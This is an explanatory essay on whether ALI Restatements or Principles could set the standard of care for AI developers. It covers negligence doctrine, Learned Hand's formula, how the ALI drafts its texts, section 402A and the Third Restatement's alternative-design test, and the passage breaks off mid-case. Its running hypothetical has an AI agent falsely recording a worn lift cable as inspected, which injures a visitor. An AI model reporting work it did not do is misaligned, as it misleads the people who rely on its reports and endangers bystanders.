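# Can expert-drafted restatements of law set the standard of care for AI developers?

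## Negligence, the standard of care and the making of Restatements

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone and no statute specifies what its developer should have done, an American court decides who bears the loss under tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for causing harm. Tort law requires people and companies to take reasonable care, but judges have barely begun to work out what that means for a company that trains and releases AI models. A Restatement might supply an answer before legislatures act. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes for courts to use. They do not bind courts, but American judges often adopt the rules in them.

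Suppose a warehouse operator uses an AI agent to schedule the upkeep of its lifts. The agent records a worn cable as inspected, the lift falls and a visitor breaks her leg. She sues the developer of the underlying model, arguing that it should have tested for such false reports before release. Legislatures have started to pass AI liability statutes, but the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they mostly have harms such as chatbot-induced suicides in mind. A lift accident is a different kind of harm, but tort law still applies to it, because tort law covers new technologies even before legislatures act.

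### Negligence, and who decides it

Most tort law is common law, which judges make by deciding particular cases. It is also mostly state law. Each state's highest court has final authority over that state's rules, so the visitor's claim could succeed in Ohio and fail in Oregon.

Her most natural claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists four elements of the claim: the defendant owed the claimant a duty, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury.

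Duty is the legal obligation to take care. The judge decides whether one exists, and in cases of physical injury it usually does. An article on the legal site Lawfare concludes that developers of the most advanced AI models already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Courts disagree, though, about whether foreseeability should be part of the judge's decision on duty. In many states the judge asks whether anyone could have foreseen the harm before recognising a duty. Under the ALI's Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty, and the jury considers foreseeability as part of breach. Iowa adopted that approach in 2009, and some other states have rejected it. An AI developer is more likely to face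 a jury under the ALI's approach, because a judge who treats foreseeability as part of duty can end the case early by finding the accident unforeseeable.

Breach is the failure to take the care that the duty requires. For most defendants, the standard of care is the conduct of a reasonable person in their position. Doctors generally owe their patients the care that prevails in the medical community, whereas in most other fields custom is only evidence of what was reasonable. The jury usually decides whether there was a breach, and the judge does so only where reasonable people could not disagree. Juries give no reasons, and their verdicts do not bind later juries, so two juries could disagree on the same facts about whether the developer in the lift case should have run another round of tests. If courts adopted a written standard as law, juries would have less freedom, because the judge could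 instruct every jury on what reasonable care included.

Causation also usually goes to the jury. The claimant must show that she would not have been injured without the breach, and that the link between the two was direct enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. The second requirement typically rules out consequences that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The developer in the lift case might argue that the operator should have checked the cable. Harm is rarely disputed when someone breaks a leg, but courts are more reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as when a business's AI agent places bad orders.

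### Learned Hand's test for carelessness

The best-known account of how to judge a missing precaution comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Soon after a tug's crew adjusted its moorings, it broke loose along with five other barges. A tanker's propeller punctured its hull, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. The tug's side had to pay for letting the barge drift. The harder issue was whether the barge's owner had also been careless in leaving it unattended and should bear part of the loss.

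Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, went through decisions reaching back to 1843 and found no general rule about absent attendants. There could be none, he reasoned, because what an owner must do depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. He then put the point in algebra. Write P for the probability, L for the loss and B for the burden. Omitting the precaution is careless when

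B < P × L

In the lift case, suppose that further testing would have cost the developer $1 million (B), and that without it there was a 1% chance (P) of accidents causing $200 million of harm in all (L). The expected loss is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million. That is twice the cost of the tests, so skipping them was careless. The expected loss would equal the cost of the tests if the chance were 0.5%. At 0.25%, it would be $500,000, and the developer could reasonably have skipped them.

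The calculation assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If the tests would have caught only two in five failures, they would have saved $800,000 of expected loss at a cost of $1 million, and leaving them out would no longer count as careless. Nobody is likely to know P for a new AI model, either. If two honest experts estimated it at 0.25% and 1%, they would reach opposite conclusions about whether the developer was careless.

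Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. He held that, with barges constantly on the move in a busy wartime port, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Judges decide admiralty cases like this one without a jury. In an ordinary negligence trial, jurors do the weighing, and the judge usually asks them only what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is more useful for organising an argument about care than for computing its result.

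The ALI has since set out the same three considerations in Section 3 of its volume on physical and emotional harm, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints. The section defines negligence as a failure to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances", and its primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. California's civil code has a similarly general rule. Both already apply to AI developers, but neither helps a court much with the lift case, because neither specifies how much testing is enough. A text on AI would have to supply that detail to be useful.

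An injured person can also seek compensation under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm however careful it was. The leading example is products liability, which spread through American courts after the ALI published section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts in 1965. A claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product in a defective condition and that the defect injured her. She doesn't have to show that the seller breached a standard of care, as she would in negligence. One justification is that a business can often absorb or insure against the loss more easily than an injured customer can.

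Much of the earlier literature on AI liability favoured the alternatives to negligence. Ramakrishnan, however, defends negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build many different products. He argues that it is flexible enough for systems with so many uses and takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. His view carries some extra weight because he is one of the two scholars drafting the ALI's text on AI.

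### How the ALI makes a Restatement

Prominent judges, practitioners and law teachers founded the American Law Institute (ALI) in 1923. They believed that the mass of decisions from dozens of state and federal courts had obscured the principles of the common law. The ALI elects a limited number of judges, lawyers and law professors as members, based on their professional achievement and interest in improving the law, according to its *About Our Members*.

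A project starts when the Director of the American Law Institute (ALI) recommends a subject and a Reporter, the scholar who will draft the text. The Council, a governing body of several dozen judges, lawyers and academics, or its executive committee must approve both. Most Reporters are law professors. According to the ALI's *Project Life Cycle*, the Reporter then writes a Preliminary Draft of part of the work and submits it for review to the project's Advisers and a Members Consultative Group. The Advisers are specialists whom the Director chooses with the Council's approval. Any ALI member may join the consultative group. According to ALI guidance, its participants need not be experts in the field, since their job is to read the draft as its eventual users would.

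Neither the Advisers nor the consultative group can require the Reporter to change the text. The founders meant the Advisers to share responsibility for it, but practice has reduced their role to criticism, as the American Law Institute (2015) explains in its handbook for Reporters, *Capturing the Voice of The American Law Institute*. The Advisers can take a straw vote, which the Reporter may disregard, but the Reporter is expected to inform the Council of any significant disagreement.

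The Council reviews a revised version, the Council Draft, and can order changes by binding vote. When it is satisfied, the text goes to the whole membership as a Tentative Draft for the annual meeting in May, where members debate it, move amendments and vote. They may approve all or part of it, or send it back. If they take a position on substance that contradicts the Council's, the revision returns to the Council. The cycle repeats, segment by segment, until both bodies have approved everything, and the Reporter then prepares the official text.

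Once the Council and the members have approved a Tentative Draft, anyone may cite it in court as the ALI's current position, so a section on one point could reach judges well before the whole work is finished. Earlier drafts circulate only inside the ALI. Shyamkrishna Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, objects that judges cannot discover why the drafters chose a phrase or what compromise lies behind it, though they often can with a statute. The public can see Tentative Drafts after the annual meeting, but his objection holds for the discussions with Advisers and in the Council, where much of the bargaining over wording takes place. The ALI no longer keeps transcripts of those discussions.

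Under the American Law Institute (ALI) handbook, a Reporter asks what most courts have decided, which way recent decisions are moving, which rule fits best with the rest of the law, and which would work best in practice, a question empirical research can help answer. If thirty states have gone one way but the twenty that looked at the issue most recently went the other, the Reporter may side with the twenty, but the text must acknowledge the departure and give reasons for it. In *Clarifying the Nature of the ALI's Work* (2017), the ALI's Director reported that people at project meetings sometimes insisted, wrongly, that a Restatement had to follow the majority.

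This freedom has limits. The handbook describes the ALI as an unelected body with "no special authority to make major innovations in matters of public policy". A Reporter generally needs some support for a rule in existing sources of law. A contrary statute also overrides any Restatement rule.

### The parts of a section, and the other kinds of ALI text

Each section of a Restatement opens with the black letter, a short rule in bold type. Comments follow, in which the drafters explain the rule's background, the reasons for it and how it applies. The Comments include Illustrations, which are brief sets of facts with the outcome under the rule. A section on testing AI models might have an Illustration much like the lift case. The Reporters' Notes come last and list and discuss the cases and other sources for and against the rule.

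These parts differ in authority. According to the American Law Institute's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), the members and the Council approve the black letter, the Comments and the Illustrations, but the Notes are the work of the Reporters alone. Judges do not always respect the distinction. Balganesh points to a 2021 decision in which the US Supreme Court cited a Reporter's Note without distinguishing it from the approved text.

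The ALI also publishes Principles and model codes. Like Restatements, they contain black letter and commentary, but they are written for different audiences (American Law Institute, 2025) and use different verbs.

| Kind of text | Main audience | Wording of the black letter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Courts | A judge's statement of existing law: a power to accept an offer "is terminated" by death | Restatement (Second) of Contracts |
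| Principles | Legislatures, agencies and private bodies; courts where an area is too new to have much settled law | A recommendation: some property "should be recharacterized" when a long marriage ends | Principles of the Law of Family Dissolution |
| Model code | Legislatures | A command: a court "shall not" pass sentence without a prior report on the defendant | Model Penal Code |

The verbs affect what a judge can do with each text. A model code has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. A judge who agrees with a Restatement can adopt its wording directly, as a description of the law the court already applies. To follow a "should" in a set of Principles, the judge has to be willing to develop the law and defend doing so. The ALI chose the form of Principles for its project on civil liability for AI, which the Council approved in October 2024.

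## How Restatements gained authority over courts

A newly published Restatement section has no more legal force than a law professor's article. It gains authority as lawyers quote it in briefs and judges cite it in support of rulings. Later the state's highest court may adopt the section, and the lower courts must then apply it because they are bound by the highest court's decisions. The section's legal force comes from that decision, since the ALI supplies only the wording. Lawyers then start to frame their claims in the section's terms, and judges use those terms when they instruct juries.

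Pennsylvania went through these steps with section 339 of the first Restatement of Torts, which the ALI adopted in 1934. The section made landowners liable to trespassing children for some hazards whose danger far outweighed their usefulness to the owner. Balganesh's *Relying on Restatements* describes how the state's Supreme Court adopted the section in the 1940s and announced in 1949 that conflicting earlier decisions were no longer authority. Later judges decided cases about trespassing children from the section's wording and paid little attention to the older decisions.

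Courts' reliance on the Restatements went well beyond one section. In 1951 Herbert Goodrich, then the ALI's Director, described a study of Pennsylvania decisions from 1939 to 1949, which found that the court had relied on the Restatement of Torts in three out of four cases that raised a new point. He also repeated the account of a lawyer who, while waiting for his case in a Pennsylvania court, saw the judge ask for the Restatement's view when counsel failed to mention it. Goodrich was hardly a neutral observer, and Pennsylvania, where the ALI has its offices, was unusually receptive. The US Virgin Islands went further, with a statute that makes Restatement rules the law unless local law is to the contrary.

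The ALI has counted court citations to its Restatements since its early years. In 1937 Goodrich reported 3,482, of which 3,023 came from state courts and 459 from federal courts. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* (Toke, 1996) gives 114,145 appellate citations up to March 1991, about 40% of them to the Restatements of Torts. *When Legislatures and Agencies Rely on Restatements of the Law* (American Law Institute, 2019) puts the total above 210,000 by July 2019. If the two later counts cover the same courts, judges added roughly 3,400 citations a year after 1991, about as many each year as the ALI had found in total by 1937.

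Adoptions are much rarer than citations, and each one matters more. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2023) reports that in the fiscal year 2022–23 the highest courts of seven states (Arizona, Delaware, Idaho, Montana, South Carolina, Vermont and West Virginia) adopted at least one section. State courts cited Restatements and Principles more than 1,000 times that year, including 462 citations to the Restatements of Torts. Many adoptions settle minor points. In one of the Idaho cases, a landowner had installed a drain to protect a private road, and a neighbour with a right to use the road filled the drain with rocks, believing that it would interfere with snow-ploughing. The court adopted a section on damages from the second Restatement of Torts and allowed the landowner the full cost of repairing the drain.

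These counts are a crude measure of influence because the ALI's published lists of citing cases do not separate courts that treated a section as law from courts that mentioned it among several sources. Balganesh adds that the lists are partly circular, since judges have one more reason to cite a section when they see that a growing number of courts have cited it.

### Section 402A and its forty cases

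The strongest precedent for an ALI text that led the courts is section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965. Before it, a person injured by a defective product had to prove negligence or sue for breach of warranty, the seller's implied promise of quality. Because warranty was a matter of contract, many courts allowed the claim only if the person had bought directly from the defendant, a requirement called privity. Sellers could also disclaim the warranty in the small print.

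On the traditional account, privity also protected manufacturers from negligence claims. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, finds that nineteenth-century American courts routinely ignored or rejected that defence. If she is right, the real novelty of section 402A was that plaintiffs no longer had to prove carelessness.

Under the section, a business that sells "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for physical harm the product causes to that person or her property, if the product reaches her without substantial change. The seller is liable even if it took "all possible care", and even if it had no contract with her.

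William Prosser, the Reporter, started with a much narrower rule. Drafts in 1961 and 1962 covered only food and products for intimate bodily use, according to Pushaw (2025) in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*. Most states already held sellers of these goods liable. In 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the California Supreme Court imposed strict tort liability for a defective power tool. The following year Prosser persuaded the ALI to extend the section to "any product". The ALI adopted the section three times in all, which Prosser cited in 1966 as a sign of how quickly the law was moving.

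Prosser supported the final version with an appendix of forty cases. Apparently nobody questioned the list until George Priest of Yale examined it in the 1980s. He found that only three of the cases clearly endorsed strict products liability and that five others possibly did. In the remaining thirty-two, the courts had only relaxed the privity requirement and allowed claims for breach of warranty or negligence. Toke counts just one supporting case, *Greenman*. Priest and Toke probably define support differently, since Priest's three included *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, a 1960 New Jersey decision that made a car dealer strictly liable in contract, not in tort. On either count, at least four-fifths of the cases did not support the rule Prosser cited them for.

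Fourteen states nevertheless adopted the section within three years, and 41 within ten, according to Pushaw. A chart from the late 1980s, reported by Toke, lists 37 states and the District of Columbia with the ALI's version, seven states with another form of strict products liability, and five (Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia) with none. These total 49 states, so either the chart or Toke's report of it omits one. Pushaw's figure is compatible with the chart if the 41 include some states with variants. In five states, including Maine and South Carolina, the legislature enacted the rule. Congress also modelled part of a 1986 statute on vaccine injuries on one of the section's Comments, according to the American Law Institute.

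Courts soon applied the section to cases that its drafters may not have had in mind. Priest argued in 1989 that the drafters meant it for manufacturing defects, which are flaws in a single item, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. Of the 54 examples in the Comments, 51 are of that kind. From the late 1960s, courts extended strict liability to missing warnings and to design defects, which affect a whole product line. In design cases, many judges asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. They took this consumer expectations test from two Comments that, on Priest's reading, the drafters meant to limit liability. Wisconsin's Supreme Court adopted the section in 1967 but those Comments only eight years later, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin. Other scholars dispute Priest's account of the drafters' intent. Pushaw, who defends it, describes Priest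 as a friend and mentor.

If courts treated an AI model as a product, cases would usually concern its design and warnings, because every copy of a model is the same. A model that records a worn lift cable as inspected is more like a badly designed car than a cracked bottle, and Section 402A's drafters wrote least about design defects.

### Why courts followed it

Judges might have followed section 402A because it described existing law accurately, because its reasons persuaded them, or because it was convenient. Which of these explains their decisions matters to anyone who hopes an ALI text could do for AI what section 402A did for products.

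Given what Priest found in the forty cases, courts cannot have followed the section simply because it was accurate. Judges may still have believed it was, since it came with a long list of decisions and the ALI's approval. The section also described the results of cases more accurately than it described doctrine. Priest thought that by 1964 people injured by manufacturing flaws were usually winning anyway, because judges stretched the rules on warranty and negligence to let them. Prosser's rule made explicit what many of those judgments had in common. This suggests that courts can accept a section that goes well beyond their stated doctrine if it stays close to how they decide cases. A text on AI would need a similar body of outcomes to benefit in the same way.

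Scholars had worked out strong reasons for strict liability before the ALI acted. Manufacturers know far more than consumers about their products and control the products' safety. They can spread the cost of accidents by adding a little to the price, and they have more reason to prevent accidents if they pay for them. Fleming James and Friedrich Kessler developed much of this argument from the 1930s, and by the late 1950s nearly all legal academics supported it.

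Good arguments alone did not move courts quickly. Justice Roger Traynor argued for strict liability in a separate opinion in California in 1944, and his own court took nineteen years to agree. After the ALI's vote, fourteen states adopted strict liability within three years. Scholarly agreement and the ALI's endorsement came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, but the endorsement probably accounts for much of the speed.

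Some courts weighed the reasons for strict liability themselves. In *Suvada v. White Motor Co.* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court reviewed the history, scholarship and leading cases before concluding that public policy favoured strict liability. It noted only afterwards that its views coincided with section 402A. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, by contrast, adopted the section's language as state law in 1966.

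Restatements also gained authority because their short, numbered rules were easy to plead and cite. Lawyers for injured people had begun to organise, and in the 1960s the American Trial Lawyers Association ran an exchange through which members shared information on recent cases, tactics and expert witnesses. Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey argued in 1994 that these lawyers' financial interests were the main force behind the new law. Pushaw replies that the lawyers repackaged ideas that scholars had already developed. The two accounts are compatible, since lawyers with a financial reason to sue still needed legal arguments.

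But convenience only partly explains why courts followed the Restatements. Citing one saves a judge the trouble of finding the cases that state a rule, but as Balganesh points out, that does not explain why she would accept a rule that changes the law. Section 402A also did not stay convenient for long. Toke notes that its key definitions are circular, because a "defective condition" is one that is unreasonably dangerous, and both terms depend on what the consumer contemplates. The circularity did little harm when a bottle exploded, but the definitions gave judges little help with a disputed design, so they had to devise their own tests.

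The remaining explanation is trust in the ALI itself. In 1940 a Pennsylvania court said it accepted a section out of "faith in the object and character of the Restatement". Priest gave a similar explanation for section 402A, arguing that lawyers and judges saw the ALI as the conservative legal establishment, so its approval reassured them about a radical rule. Courts could trust an ALI text on AI for the same reason, but Toke argues that judges will defer only while the ALI stays reasonably faithful to existing law. The ALI's next text on products liability tested that deference by requiring most plaintiffs challenging a product's design to show a reasonable alternative.

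### What adoption costs later courts

Balganesh argues that adopting a Restatement burdens later judges. He sorts courts by how they use one. Some, like the Illinois court in *Suvada*, treat it as expert opinion, working out a rule from precedent and policy and citing the section in support. Others use it to choose between conflicting lines of cases. In 1997, when New York's highest court decided whether clients could see their former lawyers' files, it reviewed both lines of authority itself before siding with the majority position, which was also the Restatement's. Less careful courts accept the ALI's word on which position is the majority one. Many courts go further and treat the section as the law itself, starting from its text as they would with a statute.

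The form of a Restatement encourages courts to treat it like a statute. The ALI's founders wanted the black letter to have "the care and precision of a well-drawn statute", and its numbered rules look like one. But the rules come from judicial opinions, and American courts have long warned against reading an opinion's sentences as though a legislature had enacted them. Courts can easily forget that warning when they read a Restatement. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court decided whether sending unwanted emails to a company's computer system was a trespass to its property. It asked what was actionable "under section 218" of the second Restatement of Torts, although section 218 only summarises earlier cases.

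In 1990, a Missouri appeal court went further in a case about a drug that had injured a patient. It applied a Comment to section 402A, examined the Comment's drafting history and drew conclusions from the drafters' use of the words "some" and "common". The dissenting judges objected that the Comments were explanations and did not call for this sort of reading.

Balganesh argues that such habits gradually narrow what courts can do. A common law rule ordinarily shifts a little from case to case, because each court reads the last decision in light of that case's facts and adjusts the rule to new ones. After a state's highest court adopts a Restatement section, judges go straight to the section's text and tend to ignore how the adopting court applied it. A later court that wants to change the rule must then deal with both the precedent and the wording that the highest court declared to be the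 law.

His best example is again from Pennsylvania. In 1968 its Supreme Court adopted section 357 of the second Restatement of Torts, which makes landlords liable for certain injuries when they break a promise to repair the premises. The court reasoned that a housing shortage had left tenants too weak to bargain for safe homes. Tenants' rights have since expanded considerably, notably through a landlord's implied promise that a home is fit to live in. Yet after half a century Pennsylvania courts still treated such claims as arising under section 357, with its wording unchanged. Illinois judges, by contrast, looked back to the reasoning in *Suvada* when dealing with section 402A, and they felt free to modify and supplement the rule, sometimes without mentioning the Restatement.

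These cases show that adoption can keep a rule from changing, but not how often it does. Section 357 may have lasted because Pennsylvania's judges were content with it. A high court can also overrule its own adoption, or limit the effect in advance by explaining what adoption means. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court stated that the wording of an adopted section does not control later cases as a statute would. North Dakota's Supreme Court had gone further in 1986, declaring that judges are not legislators and so cannot "adopt" any part of a Restatement, though they may cite one.

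Balganesh wants courts to make such caution routine. In his view, they should presume that a Restatement is cited only as a secondary source, and they should check the black letter against the cases behind it. When a section has several possible readings, they should prefer the one that leaves them freer to develop the law. When a statute covers the point, they should start with it.

The danger of freezing the law is greater for AI because the technology changes quickly. If a high court adopted a section that required particular tests before a model's release, judges might still be applying it after developers had replaced those tests with better ones. A more general section would last longer but give less help to a court deciding how much testing the developer in the lift case should have done.

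### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia made a more basic objection in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), a dispute between the two states over river water. The US Supreme Court's majority had relied on section 39 of the third Restatement on restitution. Under that section, a party that deliberately breaks a contract may have to hand over its profit from the breach when ordinary damages would be inadequate. Scalia wrote separately to warn that modern Restatements "are of questionable value, and must be used with caution". He argued that their drafters had stopped describing the law and were setting out their hopes for it, so a judge could not assume, without looking further, that a section described current law. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, called section 39 a "novel extension".

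Balganesh replies that Scalia had the history wrong, because reform was part of the project from the beginning. The ALI's founding committee wrote in 1923 that a restatement should be "constructive" and should cover situations that no court had yet decided. In 1934, Section 339, on trespassing children, changed the law without any hint in its text or Comments that it was doing so. Toke reports, however, that early members debated whether to use Restatements for reform and decided to confine them substantially to "a statement of the law as it is". The ALI's stated policy was therefore closer to Scalia's ideal than its practice was.

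The founders also thought a Restatement should leave out any change that would become "a matter of general public concern and discussion". In 1964 section 402A met no serious opposition within the ALI, even from lawyers who defended corporations. A rule on what AI companies owe to the public would be unlikely to avoid such opposition, and it would be difficult to keep within the founders' limit.

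Herbert Wechsler, who directed the ALI in the 1960s, gave a second reply. He argued that its members should weigh everything that a court may properly weigh. Common law judges sometimes extend the law, so a Restatement drafted by the same method will sometimes do so too. This is a good answer for a state's highest court, which has the power to make the same change. It is weaker for a federal court applying state law, which is supposed to find the state's rule, not invent one. In 1985 Robert Bork, then a federal appeals judge, observed that such courts would often be tempted simply to follow the Restatement where state law did not address an issue. AI developers will often face claims from people in other states, and many of those claims will end up in federal court.

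Balganesh concedes the practical part of Scalia's point. The black letter states old and new rules in the same declaratory tone, so a judge cannot tell them apart by reading it. Drafters sometimes help, as when a Comment to section 357 acknowledged that the rule was a minority position. But the appendix to section 402A shows that a list of supporting cases can mislead, so a careful judge has to read at least some of the cases.

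The ALI's draft Principles on AI avoid much of this objection because they openly recommend rules. They also lack the tone of settled law that helped persuade courts to adopt sections 339 and 402A.

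## The Third Restatement's disputed test for defective design

By the early 1990s, courts had spent a quarter of a century applying section 402A to design and warning claims that its drafters had barely considered, and their interpretations had diverged. The ALI decided in 1991 to restate products liability, and the next year it appointed two Reporters, James Henderson of Cornell and Aaron Twerski of Brooklyn Law School. It unanimously adopted their text in May 1997 and published it in 1998 as the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (the Third Restatement). Arnold's *Rethinking Design Defect Law* (2003), which urged Arizona to reject the new test for designs, describes heavy criticism from outside the ALI, largely from lawyers for injured people.

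### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A applied one test to every defective product. The Third Restatement has separate rules for manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the product's intended design, no matter how careful it was. For designs and warnings, the seller is liable only if it could reasonably have reduced a foreseeable risk and its failure to do so left the product not reasonably safe, a standard very close to negligence. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, the new categories helped shrink a body of liability that had grown quickly until the early 1980s.

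In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a 2016 Connecticut case, Justice Zarella explained why designs need their own rule. A jury can compare a cracked bottle with the manufacturer's specifications, but when the claimant objects to the specifications themselves, the jury needs something else to compare the product with. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement uses a "reasonable alternative design" for that comparison.

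The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and that leaving it out "renders the product not reasonably safe". The Comments list factors for the jury: the likelihood and severity of the harm, the warnings that came with the product, what consumers expected of it, any new dangers in the alternative, and the alternative's effect on cost, usefulness, durability and appearance. A claimant does not need evidence on every factor, and some cases do not require an expert. The Comments give the example of a soft toy with hard plastic buttons that a small child could pull off and choke on, where any juror can see that the maker could have attached the buttons more safely.

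The Reporters modelled the rule on Learned Hand's formula, treating the alternative design as the precaution the manufacturer failed to take. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) explains why the black letter nevertheless omits the words "negligence" and "fault". Many courts were attached to the strict liability language of section 402A, and the Reporters feared that those courts would reject the new text without a fair hearing. They put the references to negligence in the Comments so that a court could adopt the standard and still call it strict liability. The drafting was shrewd, but judges had to look in the Comments to find the change of principle.

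A lawsuit over a car seat shows how section 2(b) differs from the consumer expectations test. James Mikolajczyk was driving a 1996 Ford Escort when a drunk driver hit it from behind at high speed. His seat collapsed, his head struck the back seat, and he died of a brain injury. His widow sued Ford and Mazda. Under the consumer expectations test, she could argue simply that ordinary drivers do not expect a seat to collapse in a rear-end collision. Under section 2(b), she would have to propose an alternative design, perhaps a more rigid seat, and the jury would have to consider its effect on everyone else. The companies offered evidence that the yielding seat was safer overall and that in this crash it might have spared the passenger in the back a worse injury. A seat can therefore fall short of what a reasonable driver expects and still be the best available design. In 2008 the Illinois Supreme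 Court ordered a new trial so that the jury could weigh risks against benefits, with consumer expectations as one factor.

The consumer expectations test can also defeat a claim that section 2(b) might allow. In 2002 Maryland's highest court rejected a suit over the death of a three-year-old who had loaded a handgun and shot himself. The court reasoned that the gun had worked as any consumer would have expected, although the claimant had suggested many designs that would have been much harder for a young child to fire.

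Some products can't be made safer without destroying their appeal. Beer without alcohol, for example, is no substitute for people who want a drink. If juries could weigh the total risks of beer against its total benefits, they could in effect ban it. The Reporters thought such decisions belonged to legislatures, so they insisted on a specific alternative design. Harvey Perlman, a member of the ALI's Council, wanted the black letter to state the general principle of unreasonable risk, with a Comment describing an alternative design as the best way to prove it. The Reporters refused, but they accepted a Comment acknowledging that a court might one day find a product so dangerous, and of so little use, that it was defective even without an alternative. Henderson and Twerski's *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* defended this concession, known as the Habush Amendment, as principled and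 necessary. In 2009 Henderson and Twerski described the pressure on them to include it and wondered whether it had been a mistake, though no court had used it to condemn a whole category of products.

### The charge of a wish list

Critics attacked both the section's content and its account of the law. Frank Vandall wrote in 1997 that the Reporters had produced a "wish list" for manufacturing America, and Arnold reports that many plaintiffs' lawyers felt the same way. They objected to the content mainly because a person hurt by a machine would have to pay engineers to redesign it before a jury could hear the case, while the manufacturer already had the engineers and the records.

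The critics also complained that the Reporters had misreported the cases. In 1996 John Vargo published a survey of the states, and in its title he likened the draft to the emperor's new clothes and promised "a different weave". The Reporters replied that section 2(b) was already the majority rule. They said American courts had weighed risks against benefits in design cases for thirty years while calling the result strict liability, and that the new text only made this explicit. They thought the critics' preferred test would leave manufacturers at the mercy of "the jury's whim".

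Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, rejects the Reporters' defence. He argues that the law was sharply divided in the 1990s and still is, and that the ALI chose one side and presented its choice as a summary of the law. He sees two ideas of responsibility beneath the disagreement over tests, negligence and enterprise liability. Enterprise liability holds that a business should bear the cost of the accidents its products cause, whether or not it was careless, and spread that cost among everyone who benefits from the products.

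Twerski and Henderson deny that American courts ever adopted enterprise liability, but they define the term differently from Keating. Twerski and Henderson mean a rule that would make manufacturers pay for all the harm their products cause, defective or not. Keating means strict liability for defective products, with consumer expectations helping to decide what counts as defective. Courts did adopt that after 1965, so the Reporters' denial does not answer him. Clune (2024) defends the consumer expectations test on related grounds, arguing that section 2(b) erases the difference between products liability and negligence and lets judges end cases before a jury can weigh the factors.

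### Reception in the courts

Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the section before the ALI had finished it. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), the court considered a tentative version and worried that it would make it too hard for claimants to win, for example by requiring them to hire experts in every case. The court kept the consumer expectations test but told juries to weigh risks and benefits as part of that test when the design was complex. A concurring justice thought this "dangerously close" to the requirement the court had just rejected. Twerski and Henderson complained that the court had gone out of its way to embarrass their project, since the claimants had proved several alternative designs and would have reached the jury under either rule.

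The Connecticut court declined to change course in *Izzarelli*, but it confined the ordinary consumer expectations test to a small class of fairly obvious cases. Justice Zarella, joined by one colleague, wanted to adopt the Third Restatement outright. He pointed out that its final Comments had answered the worry about experts.

Other high courts also refused, including Missouri's in 1999 and Kansas's in 2000. In 2001, New Hampshire's high court found that the alternative design requirement placed too heavy a burden on claimants, and Wisconsin's objected that section 2(b) made strict liability claims harder to win than negligence claims. Wisconsin's legislature nevertheless enacted an alternative design requirement in 2011. By contrast, a 2010 survey by Bexis, a blogger who defends product manufacturers in court, lists Georgia and Iowa among the states whose highest courts had followed section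 2, and reports that Kentucky's had accepted the alternative design requirement while reserving judgment on the rest of the section.

In 2009 Twerski and Henderson published their own count:

| Rule for ordinary design cases | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires an alternative design | 5 | Louisiana, New Jersey, Texas |
| Court decisions require one | 20 | Alabama, Georgia, Iowa, Michigan |
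| The claimant may use either test | 11 | California, Connecticut, Florida |
| Consumer expectations alone | 5 | Kansas, Nebraska, Oklahoma |

Courts in Colorado, Illinois, Nevada and New Hampshire weighed risks against benefits but treated an alternative design as only one factor. Missouri's courts asked jurors only whether the product was "unreasonably dangerous".

The 25 jurisdictions that clearly required an alternative design were just under half of the 52, counting the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The Reporters still called their test the "strong majority rule" because they believed courts in most other states reached the same results under different names.

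Twerski (2020), in *An Essay on the Quieting of Products Liability Law*, counted seventeen states that let claimants recover under a consumer expectations test, but argued that in fifteen of them claimants in practice offered an alternative design. Twerski (2025), in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement*, concluded that a majority of jurisdictions had adopted the alternative design standard. He found the case law mixed on another disputed rule, under which a drug's design is defective only if no class of patients should receive it.

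West Virginia's highest court settled the question for its own state in June 2024. Judith Shears received a mesh sling made by Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and the mesh eroded into her bladder. Her expert proposed two materials that he thought were far less likely to erode. The federal trial judge excluded that evidence because the state's pattern jury instructions, which are model wordings for trial judges, required an alternative that "eliminated the risk", and these materials would only have reduced it.

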